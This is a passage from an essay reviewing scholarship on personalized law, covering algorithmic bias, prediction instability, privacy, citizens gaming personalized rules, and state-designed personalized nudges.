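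In an earlier Yale Law Journal article on criminal risk assessment, Mayson argues that the problem lies deeper than bad data, in prediction itself, because all prediction relies on the past. Suppose the second driver is more likely to crash because the local roads are worse and a night job leaves her short of sleep. An accurate model will give her a lower speed limit, and if past discrimination helped determine who lives and works there, the model will perpetuate its effects. To respect Ben-Shahar's restriction on counting past discrimination against its victims, lawmakers would need to know how much of her risk comes from discriminatory policies. They would also have to let her drive faster than other people who are equally likely to crash, which would lose some of the benefit of precision.

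Ben-Shahar and Porat anticipated part of this. In chapter 7 they acknowledge that big data could perpetuate historical biases, and in chapter 8 they claim that algorithms have a unique advantage in reducing and even eliminating disparate impact. Mayson says the book does not address the racial impact at length. According to its table of contents, it has about two pages on data that echo past bias and four on disparate impact. Ben-Shahar was more guarded in the February 2022 podcast than he and Porat were in chapter 8. Answering the host, and without mentioning Mayson, he said it is easy to blind an algorithm to race but "very hard to prevent the disparate impact", because "Everything in America is correlated with race." He still thought, from his reading of economics and computer science, that it could be done.

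The book's stronger reply is that uniform laws also have unequal effects that nobody intended. A flat fine, for example, can ruin a poor driver and barely trouble a rich one. According to Ben-Shahar, the bail algorithms he admires would also put "far fewer Black people" in jail. But those algorithms would replace the discretion of judges, who now decide bail case by case. Personalized speed limits would still let police officers choose which cars to stop, unless cameras took over enforcement.

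### Whether a fair rule needs to know a person's race

In the invented example, lawmakers could correct the bias without using race. If they divide each driver's tickets by the local rate of detection, they get a hundred speeding trips for each driver. The correction fails if officers on the same street stop Black drivers more often than white ones. Five tickets would then reflect less speeding by a Black driver than by a white one, and the model could not correct for the difference without data on the driver's race.

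Removing every input that correlates with race is not a promising alternative. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that it is far from obvious what counts as a proxy for race, though critics often mention zip code, income and prior arrests. Ben-Shahar lists income and past behavior among the factors he considers far less constitutionally problematic than race. A legislature that removed both would have much less information for personalizing the law. Mayson's Yale article calls excluding such factors superficial at best and counterproductive at worst. She says the same of adjusting the algorithm to equalize its predictions and of giving up algorithms altogether, so she is not simply arguing for a return to human judgment.

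Xiang (2021) favors causal methods that use race as a variable to cancel the relationships in the data that stem from it. American law may not allow this. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that not every race-conscious effort to reduce bias is discrimination, and that courts should decide whether an effort is discrimination before they demand a special justification for it. But in 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave applicants fixed points for race, and in 2023 it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A weight in a formula looks a lot like fixed points, even when its purpose is to remove a bias. That is a problem for Ben-Shahar and Porat's argument that many small weights make a suspect factor acceptable.

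Designers can also use group membership to choose and test a model without giving the model that information as an input. Singh and Castillo searched among models of similar accuracy for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They found models that were more accurate than the one in use and had smaller gaps. But they had to know each person's group to measure the gaps. A state would likewise need data on race just to check whether its race-blind speed limits were fair. In the case of biased officers on a single street, it would probably need to use race in the rule as well.

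### Grievances that nobody shares

Someone also has to notice an unfair rule and get it changed. In *The Political Economy of Personalized Law*, Alexander Stremitzer of ETH Zurich defends uniform rules as a protection for minorities. He expects bad personalized law to be hard to get rid of. One reason is that a harsh uniform rule also affects people with influence. If a state lowered every speed limit to 50, legislators would have to obey it too and would hear complaints from everyone they knew. In the example, hardly anyone else has reason to object to the second driver's limit of 50. Her neighbors might have limits of 49, 53 and 56, each for a slightly different mix of reasons, and a lawyer suing for all of them would struggle to say what they had in common.

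A researcher with the state's records could easily compare average limits by race and get better evidence than most people can gather about traffic stops. This supports Ben-Shahar's view that bias is easier to prove in an algorithm than in a police officer. But someone has to suspect a problem, care enough to look, and have access to the records. Stremitzer fears that personalized law could degenerate into a social credit system, and he calls for research on how fair ordinary people would find it. Ben-Shahar had raised a related danger in the podcast two years earlier, saying it "could crash the system" if people began to see their own treatment as systematic discrimination.

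### When the score changes and the person does not

Gillis separates the prediction about a person from the later step in which the law turns that prediction into a rule. She uses credit risk to show prediction instability, in which small changes to the training set (the past cases from which a model learns) can change a borrower's risk score while the model's overall accuracy remains stable. The choices designers make when they first build a model can also lead to different rules, but Gillis concentrates on what happens as later versions replace it.

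A model's accuracy can stay the same while its predictions for individuals change, because accuracy measures only the share of predictions that are right. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 drivers as safe or dangerous and gets 800 right. An update then corrects 50 of its mistakes and introduces 50 new ones. Its accuracy is still 80%, but 100 drivers have a new classification. If the two versions had no mistakes in common, that number would be 400.

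More recent research has found the same effect in other fields. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that diagnostic predictions for some patients depended on a random seed, an arbitrary number used in training. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that such disagreement between models is inherent in training when perfect accuracy is impossible. They read the European Union's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They suggest that providers train several comparable models and tell users how much the models disagree about each individual.

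The disagreement is not always severe. Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019, and tested their models on the people released in 2019, whose five-year observation period ended in 2024. The models weighted the prisoners' characteristics differently, but they agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case. This is encouraging for simple scoring systems, but it is weaker evidence about the radical version of personalized law, which would use more complex models and far more data than the 43 characteristics in the Catalan records.

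Instability matters more for a legal rule than for a single loan application, because the rule continues to bind the person after each update. If a twenty-year-old's minimum purchase age rises from 19 to 22 when the state retrains its model, she loses a right she had the week before, although nothing about her has changed. Frankfurter's remark does not help Ben-Shahar here, because the law is treating the same person unequally.

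A defender could reply that two human judges might also disagree about her. Cen and Raghavan think human mistakes at least vary, so an applicant whom one employer overlooks may impress another, whereas a widely used algorithm can repeat the same mistake everywhere. If one safety score set her minimum ages for driving, drinking and flying, an error in it would affect all three.

The state could keep the same model for years, but its predictions would go out of date. It could group scores into broad bands so that most small changes in a score made no difference, but anyone near a boundary would face a larger jump. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk level that any of the similarly accurate models assigns, and they find that this policy deals with the arbitrariness effectively. A similar policy for speed limits would give each driver the highest limit that any of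 the models supports, and other road users would bear the added risk. For the right to withdraw from a purchase, each buyer would get the longest period that any of the models supports, at the seller's expense.

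## Privacy, gaming by citizens and steering by the state

Testing a personalized rule for racial bias requires data on race, and writing the rule requires far more data. To set one driver's speed limit, the state might combine license and accident records it already has with braking data from an insurer and sleep data from the maker of a fitness tracker. In their chapter on data, Ben-Shahar and Porat ask whether it is realistic to expect companies to share such databases with the government. They also see the danger if companies do, and at the outset of the book they call personalized law "alarming because it gives the government immense data about its citizens".

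### Opting out

Ben-Shahar repeated the warning after the book came out. He told the University of Chicago Law School in 2022 that so much data in the government's hands might "raise a greater chill in our bones" than the same data held by Facebook, Google or Amazon. In his 2023 Verfassungsblog essay, he described how China uses reputation scores to silence dissent and deny people basic services, and called this a "startling warning". He then assumed a benevolent government for the sake of argument, so that he could discuss the quality of social media data. Eidenmueller, who fears a totalitarian dystopia, would not grant that assumption.

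Ben-Shahar and Porat had already responded to privacy concerns in the book, where they treat people's own interests in privacy separately from society's interest in data protection. They argue that because some people care about privacy more than others, lawmakers could personalize privacy protection too and let people opt out of some sensitive treatments. Porat suggested something similar in his 2019 lecture and added that people could look up their profiles and correct them.

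Opting out works well for rules that serve the person they apply to, but badly for rules that protect other people. A man who does not want the state to guess how he would divide his estate can accept a standard division or write a will. But suppose the uniform speed limit is 55 miles per hour and a driver expects a personal limit of 50. She will opt out whether or not she cares about privacy, so the personal limits will not apply to the drivers the state most wants to slow down. If the state instead gives everyone who opts out a limit of 50, a careful driver who would have had 60 must accept a limit ten miles per hour lower to keep her privacy.

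One person's refusal also does little for society's interest in privacy, because the state would still hold files on everyone else. It could use the files of people of similar age, address and income to guess a good deal about the person who refused.

In his 2020 response to Porat and Strahilevitz's work on default rules, Birnhack, of Tel Aviv University, objected that they assumed privacy must conflict with efficiency, and that they considered how the state would collect data but neglected how it would process them. He understands privacy as control, meaning a person's legal power to decide what happens to data about them. (He did see a possible advantage in personalized defaults for the digital records that people leave behind when they die.)

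One of Porat's own examples shows why controlling data collection is not enough. In his lecture, a shopper gives a merchant an ID, and the merchant learns the shopper's profile to apply the right terms. A merchant who sees a thirty-day cooling-off period, when most customers get seven days, learns that the state considers this customer rash. Her legal protection reveals this even if she has given the shop no other information about herself, and a dishonest seller could exploit it.

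### What tracking drivers has achieved

Ben-Shahar's main reply to privacy objections has been to ask what is lost by protecting privacy. There is now some evidence for his figure of 12,000 lives a year. His *Why Fear Data*, a draft of a later book, surveys research on usage-based car insurance, in which drivers let an insurer track how they brake, turn and accelerate, and pay a premium based on their score. In a study of one million drivers, those who opted in became 30% safer on average while the insurer was monitoring them. Another study found that drivers braked hard 21% less often within a couple of months.

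He also cites a study in which total fatal accidents fell by 4.61% when 9% of policyholders switched to tracking, and calculates that fatal accidents among those policyholders must have fallen by 51%. This assumes that they previously accounted for 9% of fatal accidents, but Ben-Shahar thinks they were probably already the safest drivers. If they accounted for only 6%, the same calculation gives a fall of 77%. That is hard to believe of any safety measure, so something besides tracking may have contributed.

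The 30% figure, if correct, measures the effect of insurers tracking drivers and charging them for risky driving. Insurers could do both under a uniform speed limit, so these studies are better evidence for tracking than for personalized law. They do show that a ban on tracking can have a serious downside. California, for example, forbids insurers to track anything except miles driven, even if the driver agrees.

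The draft also changes the balance the book struck. Ben-Shahar now argues that privacy law focuses too much on intrusions on individuals and too little on social benefits and on social harms, which he calls "data pollution". He would make tracking mandatory in every car, like seatbelts. A state that did so could hardly let drivers opt out for privacy reasons, though the book had promised an opt-out only from some treatments.

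### Bob and the liver queue

More data will not make rules more precise if people falsify the data or change themselves to suit the rule. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021), in *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, imagine a technology that measures everyone's health perfectly, so that hospitals can treat the sickest patients first. Bob, who has a bad liver, can move up the transplant queue by drinking a bottle of champagne, and he does so if the better place is worth more to him than the harm to his liver. Everyone he overtakes then waits longer. Under a cruder rule of first come, first served, drinking would not move him up the queue.

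Barry and colleagues divide the problem into elicitation, signaling and moral hazard. Elicitation means asking people about themselves. It works when officials can check the answer and people gain by telling the truth, as when parents claim a tax credit for their children. It fails when the truth would put people at a disadvantage. If hospitals favored kidney patients with a long life expectancy, a patient might not mention diabetes in the family. People can also be sincerely wrong about themselves. Robert Citron, the treasurer of Orange County, California, would presumably have told any regulator that he was a sophisticated investor, but he dismissed repeated warnings about his investments, and the county went through what was then the largest municipal bankruptcy in American history.

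Opting out is also difficult because others may draw conclusions from a refusal to share information. Barry and colleagues describe students who can choose whether to show employers their grades. If only the best students do, employers assume that the rest are mediocre, so the next-best students disclose too, and this continues until nearly everyone has to. Drivers who opted out of a personal speed limit could similarly be suspected of driving badly.

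Regulators can infer people's traits from their behavior instead of asking about them, but people may then change their behavior to mislead regulators. Barry and colleagues give the example of Jane, who will teach a $50 piano lesson only if she keeps at least $35. A 40% income tax leaves her $30, so she stays at home and the government collects nothing. A personal rate of 20% would leave her $40, and Jane, her student and the government would all gain. Now suppose she would actually teach for $20. She may still turn down lessons at the 40% rate, forgoing a $10 gain each time, to convince the government that she needs the lower rate. The student then loses a lesson and the government loses $20 in tax.

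Moral hazard occurs when people change the trait itself, as Bob does. Barry and colleagues give an example in which cleaning up a factory's pollution is worth $500,000 to society. One design costs $1 million to build and $300,000 to clean up. Another costs $1.1 million to build and $900,000 to clean up. A personalized rule that requires a cleanup only where the benefit exceeds the cost would apply to the first design but exempt the second. A company that anticipates the rule would pay $1.3 million in total for the first design and $1.1 million for the second, so it will build the factory that is more expensive to clean up. The company saves $200,000, but society loses the $500,000 benefit of the cleanup, for a net loss of $300,000. If every factory had to clean up, the company would choose the first design.

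This directly challenges the precision benefit, because the rule fits each existing factory perfectly and still produces a worse result than a uniform rule. Barry and colleagues think personalized law may be a valuable tool, but they argue that regulators will usually have to give up some precision to remove the incentive to cheat.

Business experience supports the critics' concern about gaming. The retailer Target predicted which customers were pregnant, but those customers had no reason to hide it. When Uber and Amazon tried to charge people according to what they would pay, customers had reason to look poor or thrifty, and some Uber riders requested rides and canceled them when they saw the price. Barry and colleagues suggest that Uber may have introduced a credit card partly to get spending data, which are harder to distort. A government could collect similar data, but it would then know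 what its citizens buy. The data that best protect against gaming are often those that privacy advocates least want the state to have.

### Traits that people cannot change

The book came out in the same year as Barry and colleagues' article and has its own chapter on the problem, *Manipulation* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2021). The chapter first discusses people who avoid improving themselves. A surgeon, for example, has less reason to acquire better technical skills if they bring a higher standard of care. It also covers people who pretend to have a trait, and arbitrage, in which someone gets around a personal rule by acting through another person. For example, a shopper with a seven-day right to return goods could ask a friend with thirty days to buy a coat for her.

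Ben-Shahar and Porat think gaming by citizens is a minor problem, mainly because each trait usually has only a small effect on any legal command. If a speed limit depended on 200 traits, and none could change it by more than a quarter of a mile per hour, a driver would have to fake at least forty of them to gain ten miles per hour. Gaming may also be discouraged because the same trait can affect several commands. Someone who pretends to be careless to get more consumer protection might also get a lower speed limit.

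This defense works against a driver who fakes one trait at a time, but many traits change together. Someone who takes up jogging to look healthy changes their fitness tracker records, shopping history and social media feed at once. Barry and colleagues point out that professionals can also alter data for many people. A doctor who thinks all her patients deserve the better artificial hip could choose tests or report outcomes that favor it. If many commands depend on the same safety score, raising that score improves them all.

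Where gaming would still be a serious problem, Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest using immutable characteristics, such as age, because people cannot manipulate them. But the other obvious candidates are race and sex, which raise the constitutional problems that personalized law was supposed to reduce. Immutable traits are also poor guides to how an individual behaves, and a rule that relied on them would go back to sorting people into large groups.

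Their other suggestion is to use hypothetical characteristics, which presumably means judging people by the traits they would have had if the law had given them no reason to change. The surgeon who avoided training would still owe the care of someone with the normal training for her job. Barry and colleagues consider a similar remedy for factories, in which inspectors treat a dirty design as a clean one if the company chose it to escape the rule. They expect this to be costly and imperfect because inspectors would have to reconstruct the company's motives. The remedy seems more practical for the surgeon, since a hospital knows roughly what training her job requires.

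Arbitrage needs separate limits, and a state could forbid people to buy things for others whose rights differ from their own, as many places already forbid adults to buy alcohol for teenagers. Enforcing such a ban every time someone buys a coat would be absurd and probably unnecessary. Enforcement would matter more for alcohol, because under personalized law friends of the same age would often have different rights to buy it.

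Some changes in behavior are what lawmakers want. A driver who brakes gently only to earn a higher speed limit is still driving more safely, at least while the tracker is on. Porat mentions, by contrast, lenders who discovered that people who stick pads under their furniture to protect the floor tend to repay their loans. Once borrowers know this, anyone can spend two dollars on pads, and the pads no longer predict repayment. Lawmakers could therefore reduce harmful gaming by choosing inputs that cause or prevent the harm over inputs that merely correlate with it, though they would lose some predictive power.

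### Too complex to game or to contest

Barry and colleagues doubt that having hundreds of inputs would protect a rule from gaming for long, though it may be hard at first to work out what to fake. Website owners spend tens of billions of dollars a year on improving their search rankings, although Google keeps its ranking methods secret. In London, a backyard shed that had never served a customer became the top-rated restaurant on TripAdvisor. If a regulator let people ask how the law would apply to them, they could submit thousands of invented cases and see which details changed the answer.

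Secrecy also causes waste. Barry and colleagues imagine Alex, an avid climber to whom the algorithm would already give the better artificial joint. She does not know this, so she buys a fitness tracker and enters a marathon to make sure she gets it. People with only a vague idea of how a rule works may still act on it if the reward is large enough.

Ben-Shahar and Porat's point that personalized commands may be easier to know than uniform ones is only a partial answer. A driver can see a speed limit of 50 on her dashboard without knowing whether the state has confused her with someone else. She needs to see her file to correct that mistake, and even if the file is accurate, she needs to know which factors count in order to challenge one she thinks is unfair. Someone trying to game the system would also want to know how much each factor counts. A legislature could therefore show people their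 data and publish the list of factors, but disclose the exact weights only to courts and independent auditors.

That arrangement would allow most individual complaints, but someone who thinks the law gives a legitimate factor too much weight would need an auditor's help to prove it. Publishing the factors would also invite some gaming. The right to correct a profile would bring back the elicitation problem, because people would report errors that hurt them more readily than errors that helped them, so officials would have to verify the corrections. Still, it would be worse for the state to rely on secrecy to prevent gaming. Klass worries that lawmakers could hide misconduct in a personalized system, and *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* warns that injustice is harder to detect without uniform rules. Secrecy would make both problems worse.

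The state could publish everything about rules that carry little risk of harmful gaming. If people learn exactly how an algorithm would divide their estate, they can at worst change the division, which they could already do by writing a will.

### Nudges fitted to the person

The state can also manipulate citizens. A nudge steers a person's choice without forbidding anything, and a personalized nudge is fitted to that person's traits. Tor (2024), in *Personalized Behavioral Regulation Is Here*, calls personalized nudges the most developed and widely used form of personalized law, and treats them as a case study of its potential and challenges. This uses the word "law" loosely, since many nudges are not legal rules. But Ben-Shahar and Porat would personalize default rules, which can work as nudges.

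Tor's article appeared in the June 2024 issue of the Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies. Ben-Shahar and Porat (2024) published a sixteen-page article in the same issue, directly after Stremitzer's comment on their book. This placement does not establish that their article replies to Stremitzer or Tor.

Behavioral Scientist's *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal* describes a nudge that few people would mind. Researchers connected a text-message service to a database of American student aid applications. The service reminded students who had not begun an application to start, reminded those halfway through to finish, and told those who had finished about the next steps. University enrollment rose. The messages needed only one fact about each student, and they helped students do something they probably wanted to do.

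*Personalized nudging* distinguishes personalizing the choice a nudge encourages from personalizing how the nudge is delivered. The student messages personalized the choice. A government could personalize delivery by telling one student that her friends had already applied and frightening another with the deadline, depending on what each responds to. This is more troubling, because it uses a person's psychological weaknesses and would work just as well for a choice that was bad for her.

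Defaults raise the same concern with higher stakes. In his 2019 lecture, Porat said that about 10% of people in Germany donate their organs after death and about 90% in Austria, mainly because Austria presumes consent and Germany does not. He proposed a personalized default as one solution. If an algorithm set each person's default by predicting what that person would want, it would respect people's wishes better than either country's rule. But a health ministry that wanted more organs could use similar data to find people who would object to donating but never get around to opting out, and make them donors by default. Everyone could opt out under either system, so the right to opt out isn't enough to distinguish a helpful default from a manipulative one. An auditor would have to check whether the algorithm was designed to predict wishes or to maximize donations.

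Nudges can also burden the people they steer. In work that Notre Dame Law School summarized, Tor objects that governments often treat nudges as "a free lunch" and rarely measure their private costs. An unnecessary text message wastes a few seconds of a student's time, but a default that steers a worker into the wrong pension could cost her thousands of dollars. Personalization should reduce such mistakes if the data are good, but it also makes them harder to notice because the worker's colleagues may have different defaults.

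Tor (2022), in *Digital Nudging Potential and Pitfalls*, adds that personalization can make digital nudges more potent, that their workings are opaque, and that private companies such as internet platforms play a central part in delivering them. Someone who responds to a well-chosen message may not know that anybody tried to influence her, unlike a driver with an unusually low speed limit, who knows that the state has restricted her. The platforms' role also complicates Eidenmueller's advice that the state should control private personalization first, because a government has less reason to restrain platforms that it depends on to steer its citizens.
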